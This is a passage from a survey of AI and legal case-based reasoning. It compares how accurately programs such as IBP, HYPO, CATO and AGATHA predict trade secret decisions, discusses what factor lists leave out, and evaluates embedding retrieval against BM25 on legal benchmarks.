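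CATO's counts in the table add up to 193 and the others to 186, so at least one of CATO's must be a misprint. Bench-Capon's text gives 184 cases and an accuracy of 91.8 percent for IBP. The open-source guide gives 186 cases, as the table does. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison. Bench-Capon also mentions a program that learned rules from the cases and reached 88 percent, which would put it ahead of Naive Bayes.

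Brüninghaus and Ashley report that IBP's lead over all its competitors in the 2003 evaluation was statistically significant. They also ran an ablation study, removing parts of the program to see what each contributed, and found that the issue model and the precedents both improved accuracy. It is hard to say how much the precedents added, because Bench-Capon's row for the version with only the issue model covers just 152 cases (99 right, 15 wrong and 38 abstentions).

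### What is an abstention worth?

HYPO has the lowest score of the four if abstentions count as failures, but the highest if they are excluded. It was right in 127 of the 136 cases where it made a prediction. Which score matters depends on what the user would do without a prediction.

A lawyer who gets no answer loses some time but can research the case herself. A wrong answer could persuade her to bring a hopeless claim. IBP decided 49 more cases than HYPO, getting 43 more right and six more wrong. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. IBP then scores 170 − 15*c* and HYPO scores 127 − 9*c*. HYPO scores higher only if *c* is greater than 43/6, so the lawyer would have to mind a wrong answer about seven times as much as she values a right one. HYPO scores higher than Naive Bayes once *c* is a little above two.

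HYPO's 93.4 percent accuracy covers only the 136 cases it decided, so it does not show that HYPO handled difficult cases better than IBP. HYPO presumably decided the easier cases, where the closest precedents favoured one side, and abstained where both sides had good precedents. IBP gave 170 right answers, of which at most 136 can be in cases that HYPO decided, so IBP was right in at least 34 of the 50 cases that HYPO left open.

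Bench-Capon calls the comparison a little unfair to HYPO and CATO because they were not designed to predict outcomes. In a dispute like *Structural Dynamics*, HYPO was right to report that both sides had a strong argument. But HYPO abstained in more than a quarter of these cases, which doesn't help someone who wants to know the likely outcome. Bench-Capon's table also includes a version of HYPO with no abstentions, which apparently tossed a coin whenever HYPO would have abstained. That version was right in 152 cases (81.7 percent), fewer than Naive Bayes.

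Programs that rely only on *a fortiori* reasoning have the same difficulty. *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, a master's thesis, notes that they leave a significant number of cases undecided, and tries to decide these with a conventional similarity measure. One such measure, the proportion of yes-or-no features on which two cases agree, can always produce a number. But Prakken points out that methods of this kind cannot express whether a feature counts for or against a decision. If the valve company's case and a precedent share F10, their similarity rises in the same way as if they shared a factor that helps the company.

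### How much of the accuracy comes from the factors?

IBP and the learning programs started from the same expert-coded factors. Comparing them tests different ways of reasoning from factors, but not whether factors predict outcomes better than the text of the cases does.

Naive Bayes does not represent the rules of trade secret law, such as the requirement that a plaintiff prove both value and secrecy, and it does not compare the current case with individual precedents. It still predicted 161 cases correctly, nine fewer than IBP. Much of the predictive information therefore seems to lie in the experts' choice of factors and their coding of each case. IBP's issue model and comparison with precedents added about five percentage points to accuracy and provided an explanation that a lawyer can check.

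### AGATHA and prediction from values

Several later programs used factors to predict trade secret decisions, but their developers had fewer cases to work with. AGATHA, a program from Liverpool, and ANGELIC were both tested on only 32 publicly available cases.

AGATHA searches the precedents for a theory that explains them. In the approach it follows, a theory links each factor to a social value that a decision for the favoured side would promote. Deciding for a plaintiff who took security measures, for example, encourages businesses to look after their own secrets. The precedents then show which values courts have preferred when two conflicted. Such a preference can help decide a new case even if its factors differ from those in the precedent. Bench-Capon's table includes two versions of the program. The version that searched for theories by brute force got 30 of the 32 cases right, and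 the version that used A\*, a standard search method that follows the most promising options first, got 29.

AGATHA's better score is 93.75 percent, slightly above IBP's 91.4 percent on the larger set, but with only 32 cases, a single case changes the score by about three percentage points. Even in a random sample of 32, 30 correct predictions would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 80 to 98 percent, and researchers used these cases because they were available, not because they were representative. The table doesn't give IBP's score on the same 32 cases. Bench-Capon also mentions an earlier neural network that scored above 98 percent, but its 1,500 cases were artificial, so the result is little evidence of how well it would predict real court decisions.

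Matthias Grabmair, who had worked on extending IBP, gave values a larger role in a system called VJAP. According to *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* (2017), the program builds a graph of the arguments in each case from standard argument patterns. It weighs the facts' effects on the values behind trade secret law against each other and compares the resulting trade-off with those that courts made in precedents. It then calculates a measure of confidence from the graph, predicts a winner and writes out the supporting argument.

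VJAP learns the weights in this calculation from past cases by repeatedly adjusting them. These weights are based on decisions, unlike ANGELIC's hand-picked scores, but the training data are limited. A lawyer can read the argument that VJAP produces and dispute a step in it, but a weight is harder to dispute because it doesn't come from any single precedent.

### Predicting after the event

In all these tests, an expert coded each case after the court had decided it, working from the opinion in which the judge justified the result. Some opinions describe both precautions that the plaintiff took and ones that she neglected, which would support both F6 (security measures) and F19 (no security measures). For IBP, the coders kept whichever factor the court seemed to emphasise more. But a judge ruling against the plaintiff has a reason to emphasise what she neglected. Some information about the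 outcome may therefore have entered the factors that IBP used to predict it, including F19, which is a knock-out factor.

The method also relies on judges to report the facts that count against their own decisions, and legal scholars disagree about whether judges do this adequately.

Programs that read text can have the same problem. Bench-Capon gives the example of a program, reported in the British press in October 2016, that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 percent accuracy. It used text from the published judgments because the applications and briefs the parties submitted before judgment were unavailable. Its score is not comparable with IBP's because the court, the law and the input were all different.

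Leave-one-out testing is also easier than real prediction because the library loses only the case being predicted, so it can still contain later decisions. The date and the court also affect whether a precedent is binding, but IBP's library recorded only the factors and the winner. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) presents a formal framework that infers decisions for new cases from precedents and a hierarchy of factors, and gives an example that also accounts for time and the hierarchy of courts.

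IBP's results also come from a single field of law. The open-source guide suggests that the method should suit other questions that courts often decide by weighing a fairly constant list of factors, if the law is settled and the user knows the relevant facts. Its example is whether a worker is an employee or a subcontractor, since the worker will know most of those facts. The guide advises against using IBP to predict whether someone had the intent required for first-degree murder, because few users other than the accused would have the necessary information, or to answer novel questions about blockchain contracts, because there are too few precedents. The guide's demonstration version uses only 28 cases. It is about as accurate as the full version but abstains more often.

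Even in trade secret cases, Ashley and Bruninghaus caution against relying on such predictions to estimate a case's settlement value. A lawyer making that estimate needs to know how likely her client is to win and how much money is at stake. IBP predicts the winner and gives its reasons, but it doesn't give the probability of winning a particular case.

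## What can a fixed list of factors not represent?

HYPO, CATO and IBP stored a precedent as a set of dimensions or factors and which side won. In three conference papers, Don Berman, a lawyer, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, argued that lawyers need to know more than this to judge how far a past case should guide a new one. According to Bench-Capon, in *Special Issue in Memory of Carole Hafner*, each paper concerned a different kind of information that factors leave out: the procedural setting of a decision (1991), the purposes that the law serves (1993) and the order in which courts decided the cases (1995).

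### Procedure, court and date

The precedents in HYPO's library came from several states and spanned more than a century, but the program treated them all equally. It also ignored how each dispute had reached the court. Berman and Hafner identified 32 procedural scenarios, sorted them into ten types of legal result, and asked in particular whether the court had faced a question of fact or of law.

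Suppose a jury finds that a company took reasonable precautions, and an appeal court upholds the verdict. The appeal court may have decided only that a jury could reasonably take that view, so another jury could disagree about similar precautions. A ruling that the precautions were sufficient as a matter of law would settle much more, but CATO would record either decision as a plaintiff's win with security measures (F6).

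Bench-Capon replies that HYPO was meant to model one necessary part of how appeal courts reason, so it is unfair to criticize it because that part is not sufficient in the real world. Law teachers also often discuss cases without their context. He adds that Berman and Hafner's own paper on purposes relies on one American and two English cases, decided up to 137 years apart and presented out of order.

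This is a fair defence of a program for practising arguments. It is less convincing for a program that tells a lawyer which precedents to cite, because a court may have to follow one precedent and be free to ignore another. A programmer could easily have added a date and a court to each record, but it is harder to decide how much either should count against a precedent that is otherwise closer to the new case. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in *Accommodating Change* that few researchers have followed up the work on procedure.

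### The fox, the ducks and the fish

Berman and Hafner's paper on purposes had more influence, perhaps because every program of this kind needs some way to handle a case that no precedent matches. Their answer was to ask what the law is for. One of their examples was *Pierson v. Post*, in which the fox hunter lost because he had never possessed the fox. The other two were English:

- In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707), the plaintiff made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond, shooting them and selling them. The defendant fired guns out of malice to scare the ducks away. The plaintiff won.
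- In *Young v. Hitchens* (1844), both parties were commercial fishermen. While the plaintiff was closing his net, the defendant sped into the gap, spread his own net and caught the fish. The defendant won.

In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, Bench-Capon and Sartor turned the idea into the formal method that AGATHA later automated. They attach a social value to each factor. For instance, a clear rule about possession discourages people from suing over animals they nearly caught.

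| Factor | Value behind it | Present in |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff did not possess the animal (d) | Less litigation | *Pierson*, *Keeble*, *Young* |
| The plaintiff was earning his living (p) | Productivity | *Keeble*, *Young* |
| The plaintiff was on his own land (p) | Property rights | *Keeble* |
| The defendant was earning his living (d) | Productivity | *Young* |

The method infers a ranking of values from past decisions. If a case has factors on both sides, the winner's factors must have outweighed the loser's, so the values behind the winner's factors must rank higher.

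To show how this works, Bench-Capon and Sartor treat *Young* as undecided and construct arguments for the two fishermen:

1. The defendant cites *Pierson*. The hunter lost because he did not possess the fox, and the plaintiff in *Young* did not possess the fish.
2. The plaintiff cites *Keeble*. The duck hunter did not possess the ducks either, but he won because he was earning his living. Productivity therefore ranks above less litigation, and the plaintiff in *Young* was earning his living too.
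3. The defendant can answer that the duck hunter was also on his own land. *Keeble* may then show only that productivity and property rights together rank above less litigation. This takes away the plaintiff's precedent, but it does not win the case. The defendant would still have to claim that less litigation ranks above productivity alone, and no decision supports that.
4. Alternatively, the defendant can accept the plaintiff's reading of *Keeble* and point out that he was earning his living as well. A decision for the plaintiff promotes productivity, while a decision for the defendant promotes productivity and also discourages litigation.

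The judges in *Young* seem to have used the fourth argument, on Berman and Hafner's reading. This argument assumes that two values together are better than one of them alone, which none of the precedents establishes. Bench-Capon and Sartor expect most people to accept this assumption, but they do not make it a general rule because some values may interfere with each other.

The method can produce several theories that fit the same decisions. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest choosing the one that explains more cases, provided that it is consistent, and otherwise the one that needs fewer factors. The choice can affect the outcome of a later case. Suppose a later plaintiff hunts ducks for a living on common land. He wins under the theory in the fourth argument, which leaves out who owned the land. Under a theory that includes land ownership, neither side wins until someone adds a further preference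 by hand.

*An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002), another reply to Berman and Hafner, uses values to compare conflicting precedents and to debate whether a distinction is relevant. Rissland and colleagues, two of whom built HYPO, also present Bench-Capon and Sartor's work as a response to Berman and Hafner's critique.

Values let a program go beyond its precedents, but the analyst still chooses the factors, and that choice can change what a case appears to show. None of the four factors records the defendant's malice in *Keeble*. If he lost because of it, the case does not show that productivity ranks above less litigation. The plaintiff in *Young* would then have no precedent, since his opponent was simply competing for the same fish.

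The table's entry for *Pierson* has a similar gap. Berman and Hafner describe a conflict in the case between the need for a clear rule and the benefit of hunting vermin such as foxes. The table lists only a factor favoring the defendant, so there is nothing to weigh against it. A later model of the wild-animal cases, which Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues use as an example, has entries for both malice and vermin.

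The method also derives a single ranking of values from all the precedents it uses. Values can explain why courts in different periods or places decide similar cases differently, but only if the program keeps a separate ranking for each court. A theory that combines an English decision of 1707 with a New York decision of 1805 assumes that both courts had the same priorities.

### How many cases can the precedents settle?

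Without values, a program can be sure only of what its precedents already settle. Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, sets out John Horty's version of the *a fortiori* rule. A precedent settles a new case if the new case has every factor that favoured the precedent's winner, and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. Prakken gives an example with two trade secret precedents:

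- Won by the plaintiff: deception (p), security measures (p), information available elsewhere (d), disclosure to outsiders (d)
- Won by the defendant: bribery (p), information available elsewhere (d), disclosure to outsiders (d)
- New case: bribery (p), security measures (p), reverse engineerable (d), disclosure to outsiders (d)

Neither precedent settles the new case. The defendant can distinguish the first because nobody deceived the new plaintiff and because others could reverse engineer her product. The plaintiff can distinguish the second because she took security measures and her information was not available elsewhere.

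A single difference of this kind takes a case outside the rule. The program cannot use HYPO's method of ranking by inclusion either, because Prakken proves that if two precedents with opposite winners both differ from the new case in relevant ways, neither set of differences contains the other.

The number of possible cases is also very large. CATO has 13 factors for each side, which can form 2¹³ = 8,192 sets per side and 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 pairings of one side's set with the other's. According to Bench-Capon, settling every possible conflict would take more precedents than are available, and probably more than all the cases courts have ever decided, even though one precedent settles many pairings at once. The precedent in the valve example settled 4,096 pairings. If each of CATO's 148 cases settled that many and no two overlapped, together they would cover about 606,000 pairings,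 or 0.9 percent of the total.

This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, since real cases usually have only a few factors and many of the pairings would never occur. But precedents still settle only a small share of the possible cases with at most three factors on each side. There are 142,884 such cases, and the valve precedent settles 24 of them, so 148 precedents like it would settle at most 2.5 percent. The share of real disputes settled is probably higher because some combinations recur, but a program that relied on this rule alone would still leave many disputes open.

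Dropping some of the winner's factors from a precedent's reason lets the precedent cover more cases. The plaintiff in the valve precedent had a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and security measures (F6). If the agreement alone was enough to outweigh her disclosures, the precedent settles 8,192 pairings instead of 4,096. Prakken and Sartor's 1998 method allows this, but Bench-Capon objects that nothing justifies it until a judge endorses it in an actual case. In another of Horty's models, the court that decides a precedent also determines which factors were its reason. That seems a better justification, but Horty does not specify how to find the reason. Bench-Capon suggests looking for it in the text of the decision.

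### When courts find a new consideration

All these counts assume that the list of factors is complete. The American law on searching cars, which Bench-Capon used to illustrate dimensions, shows why it may not be. Police often need a warrant for a search, but the Supreme Court makes an exception for cars because they can be driven away before police get one. The exception goes back to *Carroll v. United States* (1925), in which, according to Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues, the Court did not discuss privacy. By *South Dakota v. Opperman* (1976), it was well established that people should expect less privacy in a car. *California v. Carney* (1985) then raised the problem of a vehicle used as a home. The judges and lawyers discussed several new factors for telling a vehicle from a residence, and the decision used some of them.

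An analyst who built a program from *Carroll* alone would have had no reason to include privacy as a factor. She could add new factors later and code the old cases again, but Bench-Capon warns that it may be a mistake to analyse earlier cases in terms that courts introduced afterwards.

Suppose the analyst codes *Carroll* (1925) with a single factor for the police, the urgency of searching something that can drive away. Under the *a fortiori* rule, the precedent then settles every urgent search in which the other side has no factor of its own. If she also adds the reduced expectation of privacy in a car, *Carroll* settles only searches that have both factors. But one of the questions in *Carney* (1985) was whether police needed both factors or whether either was enough, so she would be taking a side on that question by recoding *Carroll*.

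Besides weighing factors, a court can create a test for later courts to apply. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, a case about public money for religious schools, the Supreme Court introduced a three-part test and ruled that the programs of two states violated the Constitution. Adam Rigoni calls decisions like this framework cases. HYPO and CATO treated every precedent as an example of how a court had resolved a particular combination of features. An analyst could add the three-part test to a program's list of issues, but the program would then treat the test as fixed and could not argue about the decision that created it.

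Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues describe how to update ANGELIC's tree of factors and issues when the law changes. A change may broaden or narrow a concept, alter the priority between two considerations, or reverse which side one of them favours. Sometimes changing an "and" to an "or" in a single rule is enough. But a new issue may need a set of new factors beneath it, and removing an issue can make all the factors beneath it irrelevant.

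Outright removal is rare, because courts are reluctant to abandon their own precedents. In 1966 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, gave itself the power to depart from its past decisions, and it used that power fewer than twenty times in the next forty years. Changes in priority are more common. Most of these edits affect only a small part of the tree, which is an advantage, but a person still has to notice that the law has changed.

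Berman and Hafner's third paper gave five warning signs, or "red flags", that the law on a question might be about to change. *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions* (Zheng, Grossi and Verheij, 2021) later applied a formal theory to Berman and Hafner's examples and showed how the difficulty of a decision varies over time.

### Would anyone notice that a factor is missing?

A lawyer can read CATO's 26 factors in a few minutes and notice if they omit a consideration she already knows matters. In the same way, a reader can see that malice is missing from the factors listed for *Keeble* by comparing them with a description of what happened.

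HYPO does not flag facts that its dimensions cannot represent. In USM's case, it had no dimension for the finding that Marson had acquired the blueprints improperly, and its printed argument looked as complete as if that finding had never existed. A lawyer who relied on the output without going back to the facts would not have known that anything was missing.

Gaps in the list are easier to find once a court has decided. If two cases have the same factors but different winners, the list may lack something that influenced one of the courts, though the law may also have changed between the decisions or someone may have made a mistake. Exact matches are uncommon because so many combinations of factors are possible, but a confident prediction that turns out wrong can also point to a gap. When ANGELIC predicted the wrong outcome in the Church of Scientology case, its developers could check everything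 the program had used, see that none of it explained the result, and look for a reason outside the list.

An explicit list makes gaps easier to diagnose, but usually after the fact, so it does little to help the first person whose case depends on a consideration that nobody has listed yet.

### Moving to other fields

HYPO's dimensions were specific to trade secret law, so researchers had to redo much of the work when they moved to a new field. Three later programs show some of what this involved.

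CABARET dealt with tax deductions for home offices, where the law starts from a statute. Its builders, Rissland and Skalak, had to write rules for the statute, as well as dimensions and precedents for the terms it left unclear. They also needed a way to decide when the program should switch between rules and cases. If a taxpayer satisfied all but one of a rule's conditions, CABARET could use cases to argue that she had satisfied the last one too, or that it was not really necessary. Rissland and Skalak also catalogued the strategies lawyers use in such arguments, and other researchers could reuse the catalogue.

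BankXX, which covered personal bankruptcy, needed a more elaborate representation. It could represent the same case as a collection of facts, a set of positions on dimensions, a bundle of citations and an instance of a typical story. Rissland, Skalak and Timur Friedman linked these descriptions to each other and to legal theories in a large network, which the program searched for material to use in an argument. Once it had found plenty of close precedents for one side, it gave less weight to finding more. Bench-Capon considers the evaluation of BankXX one of the most detailed in the field, but he finds no later programs that obviously derive from it.

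Bruce McLaren developed SIROCCO with Ashley for engineering ethics rather than law. The program took a description of an ethical problem and retrieved past cases and ethical principles that might help someone evaluate it. Rissland and colleagues report that McLaren tested SIROCCO with and without its knowledge of cases, and that the comparison showed how past decisions help give general principles their meaning. Reasoning from coded cases can therefore be useful in a field without binding precedents, if the field has a body of past decisions and someone willing to encode them.

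Rissland and Jody Daniels tried to reduce this labour with SPIRE, which they applied to home offices and bankruptcy. Experts analysed only a small number of cases. SPIRE compared these with the new dispute and gave the cases in the top two layers of the claims lattice to an ordinary text search engine as examples. The search engine looked for similar documents in a much larger collection. SPIRE also highlighted relevant passages, using sample excerpts that someone had gathered for each topic, such as the debtor's sincerity. A lawyer could find uncoded cases this way, but she still had to read the passages and work out how the cases compared.

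Most of the case analyses behind CATO and IBP remained unpublished, so later programs were tested on only 32 of IBP's 186 cases. This made each group's results less certain. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues thought that two of the 32 available descriptions were wrong, and other researchers had no way to check the remaining 154 for similar errors.

### Which costs come from being explicit?

Some of these problems were due to the technology of the time. When Hafner began her research in the late 1970s and early 1980s, computers had memories measured in kilobytes, and lawyers could search text only by keyword. Digital copies of court decisions are now widely available, but in his survey of HYPO's influence, Bench-Capon still thought few people would manually analyze hundreds or thousands of cases. Even with the technology of the 1990s, researchers could have published their analyses and included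 the missing dates and courts.

Any explicit list also requires someone to decide which considerations matter before the next case arrives, and to revise the list when a court relies on something else. Cheap, fast coding of cases would make it easier to go through the old ones again, but someone would still have to decide whether *Carroll* should have a factor for privacy.

Making the list longer also leaves the program with more cases that its precedents cannot settle. Suppose the plaintiff won a precedent case, and a factor favoring defendants that was absent from that case is then added to the list. The precedent now settles half as large a share of the possible cases as before, because every later defendant with the new factor can distinguish it. Often this is the right result, since someone who lives in a motor home should be able to argue that *Carroll* was about an ordinary car.

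## How does similarity between embeddings work, and does it find the right precedents?

HYPO and CATO could compare only cases that a person had already coded, and CATO's library held 148 of them. Dense retrieval, which ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's, needs no such coding. *LeCaRDv2* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) drew the cases for its retrieval benchmark from more than 4.3 million Chinese criminal judgments. Dense retrieval can also search patent, family or tax cases without anyone first listing what matters in those fields. It is less clear that a lawyer could use the cases it returns.

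### Encode, compare, rank

A search has three steps, which Premasiri, Ranasinghe and Mitkov (2025), in *LLM-based Embedders for Prior Case Retrieval*, set out as a short algorithm:

1. A neural network turns every case in the collection into an embedding. The program does this once and stores the results.
2. The same network turns the query into an embedding. The query can be a whole case, a summary of the facts or a single paragraph.
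3. The program computes the cosine similarity between the query and each stored case, then lists the cases from highest to lowest.

As before, the cosine of a query *q* and a case *d* is (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|).

In *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels*, Novotna and Harasta (2025) scaled every embedding to length 1 before searching decisions of the Czech Constitutional Court. The divisor in cosine similarity is then always 1, so the program only has to compute *q* · *d*.

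The length of judgments used to be a serious obstacle. Networks in the family of BERT, a language model from 2018, typically accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the Indian judgments in one of Premasiri and colleagues' tests average about 7,000 words. A program using such a network must cut off most of the judgment or split it into pieces and combine their embeddings. Newer networks accept up to 32,000 tokens, which covers most judgments. But the whole judgment still becomes one list of numbers, however many issues it deals with.

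### A close match on the wrong point

Suppose a pump maker sues a competitor that had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the dispute turns on that agreement. To keep the arithmetic short, give each case only three numbers. The first measures how much the text is about pumps and the second how much it is about food. The third is 1 if the defendant signed an agreement and −1 if it did not. (The coordinates of a real embedding carry no such labels, and a single fact may affect hundreds of them.)

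- Query, pumps with an agreement: (4, 0, 1)
- Case A, pumps without an agreement: (4, 0, −1)
- Case B, a recipe with an agreement: (0, 4, 1)

Each list has length √17, so the scores are

cos(*q*, A) = (16 + 0 − 1) / 17 = 15/17 ≈ 0.88

cos(*q*, B) = (0 + 0 + 1) / 17 = 1/17 ≈ 0.06.

The program ranks A far above B, although B shares the decisive fact. Matching the exploding coffee urn with the exploding boiler would be the same mistake. A judgment about pumps mentions pumps on every page but may mention the agreement in only one sentence, so a network that captures the general content of a text could easily produce numbers like these.

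Multiplying the third number by 10 in every case changes the query to (4, 0, 10) and gives each list a length of √116. A now scores (16 − 100)/116 ≈ −0.72 and B scores 100/116 ≈ 0.86, which reverses their order. With a multiplier of *w*, A scores (16 − *w*²)/(16 + *w*²) and B scores *w*²/(16 + *w*²), so any multiplier above √8, or about 2.8, puts B ahead.

### Training on labelled pairs

Nobody adjusts the coordinates by hand. Designers collect pairs of texts that someone has labelled relevant to each other, and train the network until those pairs score higher than other pairs. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *REAKASE-8B*, use a standard formula for this, the contrastive loss. For a query *q*, a relevant case *d*⁺ and several irrelevant cases *d*⁻,

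loss = −log [ e^(*s*(*q*, *d*⁺)/τ) / ( e^(*s*(*q*, *d*⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(*s*(*q*, *d*⁻)/τ) ) ],

where *s* is the similarity score and the constant τ controls how sharply differences in score count. The loss is close to zero when the relevant case scores far above the others. In the pump example, with B labelled relevant, A labelled irrelevant and τ set to 1, the loss is 1.19 for the original numbers and 0.19 after the third coordinate has grown tenfold. Training makes many small adjustments to the network's weights, each meant to reduce the loss.

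The irrelevant cases used in training matter as much as the relevant ones, because a network can learn to reject a random divorce case without learning anything about trade secrets. Tang and colleagues therefore added hard negatives, cases that shared many words with the query but were not labelled relevant. Case A would be a good hard negative for the pump maker, because the network can reject it only by detecting the missing agreement. However, an unlabelled case may be a good precedent that nobody cited, and training would then push it away from the query.

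So training can correct the ranking if the labels reflect legal relevance. If the labelers had marked A as relevant because it is about pumps, the same formula would have made the third coordinate less important.

Even a correct repair works only for some questions. Suppose the pump maker's next dispute is about whether a buyer could work out the design by taking the pump apart. Case A might then be the better precedent, but the heavy weight on the agreement would put it at the bottom of the list. Legal relevance depends on the question, as the elevator cases showed, but in the standard setup each stored case has a single embedding that is used for every question.

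### A score has no side

Cosine similarity is symmetric, since cos(*a*, *b*) always equals cos(*b*, *a*), but the relation between a precedent and a current case is not. In the precedent from the valve example, the plaintiff won with a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and security measures (F6) despite disclosure to outsiders (F10). A later plaintiff with F4 and F6 and no disclosures has an *a fortiori* case. If the two cases swap places, the defendant can distinguish the precedent, because the new plaintiff disclosed her secret and the earlier one did not.

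If 1 means a factor is present and 0 means it is absent, the two cases are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) for F4, F6 and F10. Their cosine similarity is 2/√6, or about 0.82, in either order. The score is the same even though one order settles the dispute for the plaintiff and the other gives the defendant an argument. Designers can make the score depend on the order by encoding queries and stored cases differently, but that still produces only one number for both parties.

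A distinction in CATO helps one party, and a lawyer can state it in a sentence and look up the facts behind it. A cosine similarity of 0.82 doesn't give her a reason she can argue to a judge. The network's activations may well encode that there was an agreement, but she can't tell that from the score. The score also ranks every pair of precedents, whereas HYPO's ordering can leave some pairs unranked.

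This matters less in the first stage of research, because a lawyer wants to find the precedents against her as well as those in her favour, and she can tell which are which by reading them. She mainly needs the program to put the right cases near the top.

### The rival that counts words

Researchers usually compare embeddings with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Mori, Yih and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval*, give the formula. For every shared word, BM25 adds

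log[(*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)] × *f*(*k* + 1) / [*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* · *l*/*L*)]

to the document's score. Here *N* is the number of documents in the collection, *n* is how many of them contain the word, and *f* is how often it occurs in this one. The document has length *l*, the average length is *L*, and *k* and *b* are constants, commonly 1.2 and 0.75.

The first part gives more weight to rare words. In a collection of 10,000 documents, a word that occurs in ten of them gets 6.9 and a word that occurs in 1,000 gets 2.2. The second part gives more weight to words that are repeated within a document, but each repetition adds less. In a document of average length, one occurrence counts as 1, ten count as 1.96, and the value never exceeds 2.2.

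BM25 needs no training and no list of factors either, and a user can see which words produced a score. But if one judge writes "pump" and another writes "compressor", the words don't match and add nothing to the score.

### Whole judgments from India, Canada and China

Premasiri and colleagues used four collections to compare BM25 with three recent embedding models, used without further training. They also tested LEGAL-BERT, an older and smaller network, which they had trained on pairs from IL-PCR, one of the Indian collections. They scored the methods by mean average precision. The average precision for a query is calculated by taking the share of results that are relevant down to the position of each relevant case, then averaging these shares. If a query has two relevant cases, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.75.

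| Collection | BM25 | LEGAL-BERT | Weakest of the three new models | Best of the three new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-PCR (India) | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| COLIEE 2022 (Canada) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| IRLeD (India) | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| MUSER (China) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The three new models beat BM25 by a clear margin on the three English collections. On the Chinese collection, one beat BM25, one tied with it and one did worse, although Premasiri and colleagues conclude that the new models clearly beat BM25 on all four. Two of the models have "en" in their names, which suggests that they are English models, but one of those two did best on the Chinese cases.

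LEGAL-BERT beat BM25 on IL-PCR, the Indian collection it had trained on, but did much worse than BM25 on the other three collections, one of which was also Indian. What it had learned about relevance from IL-PCR was of little use on the others.

### Chinese criminal cases

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rules Learn*, got a different result on LeCaRDv2, the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Each query is the factual part of a criminal judgment, and the program searches 55,192 candidates. Tao and colleagues tested on 700 of the 800 queries and measured recall, the percentage of relevant cases that appear among the first *k* results.

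| Results returned (*k*) | BM25 | bge-m3 | SAILER | ReaKase-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.3 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 30.7 |
| 200 | 58.9 | 47.5 | 41.2 | 54.8 |
| 500 | 70.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 77.3 | 74.5 | 78.9 | 84.5 |

bge-m3 is a general model, while SAILER and ReaKase-8B had extra training on legal texts. BM25 is clearly the best choice for someone reading the first 50 results. ReaKase-8B is better for a system that passes 500 or 1,000 cases to a second, more thorough program. Tang and colleagues developed ReaKase-8B on Canadian cases, so the Chinese collection was probably a hard test for it.

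Tao and colleagues then tried to improve BM25 by having a language model add terms to each query according to written rules, such as synonyms for the key legal concepts. Their best version raised recall from 77.3 to 82.3 percent at 1,000 results, but only from 38.3 to 39.7 percent at 50. Differences in vocabulary therefore seem to explain some of the cases that BM25 misses altogether, but very little of its trouble ranking relevant cases near the top.

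Published scores on this benchmark can mislead because researchers use it with two candidate pools of very different sizes. *JUREX-4E* (2025) describes one of about 55,000 cases and another of 1,390. A program that returned 100 cases at random would find about 7 percent of the relevant ones in the smaller pool and 0.2 percent in the larger.

### Single paragraphs

A judgment may deal with several issues, and a lawyer usually cites it for one of them, so some researchers search for individual paragraphs rather than whole judgments. Mori and colleagues used decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which normally cite a numbered paragraph of an earlier decision. The program receives the citing paragraph and has to find the cited one. The table gives recall in percent for citations from 2019 to 2021.

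| Method | First result | First 5 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 35.5 | 63.6 | 80.4 |
| Ada-v2, a general model from OpenAI | 37.3 | 61.3 | 75.5 |
| SBERT before training on this court | 31.4 | 52.1 | 64.9 |
| SBERT after training on this court | 41.8 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| LEGAL-BERT after training on this court | 42.0 | 68.6 | 81.8 |

SBERT is a small general model with 33 million parameters. After training on the court's own citations, it outperformed BM25 except at 20 results. Training on only the earliest tenth of the citations, from 2000 and before, raised its recall in the first five results from 52.1 to 64.2 percent.

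Mori and colleagues also looked at what the embeddings missed. One query paragraph discussed both the ban on inhuman treatment and the EU's rules on arrest warrants, and cited an earlier decision about the warrants. Four of the top five paragraphs retrieved with Ada-v2 were about inhuman treatment. As in the pump example, one topic seems to have dominated the embedding while the citation concerned the other.

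The team found that pairs that only BM25 retrieved shared an average of 42 three-word sequences, compared with 56 for pairs that both methods retrieved. They take this as a sign that BM25 performs better than Ada-v2 when there is less quotation. But the comparison includes only pairs that BM25 found, so it shows which of those pairs Ada-v2 tends to miss, not whether BM25 generally improves relative to Ada-v2 as the overlap falls.

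Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2026), in *UK-PRBENCH*, built a similar test from 64,284 British judgments. The program had to pick the cited paragraph out of 8,739, and the wrong answers included other paragraphs of the cited judgment. The researchers replaced the names of cited cases with placeholders so that the program could not match names. Without extra training, the best models ranked the cited paragraph first for 40 percent of the queries. Training raised the score of nomic-embed-text-v1.5 from 29 to 54 percent, the highest score.

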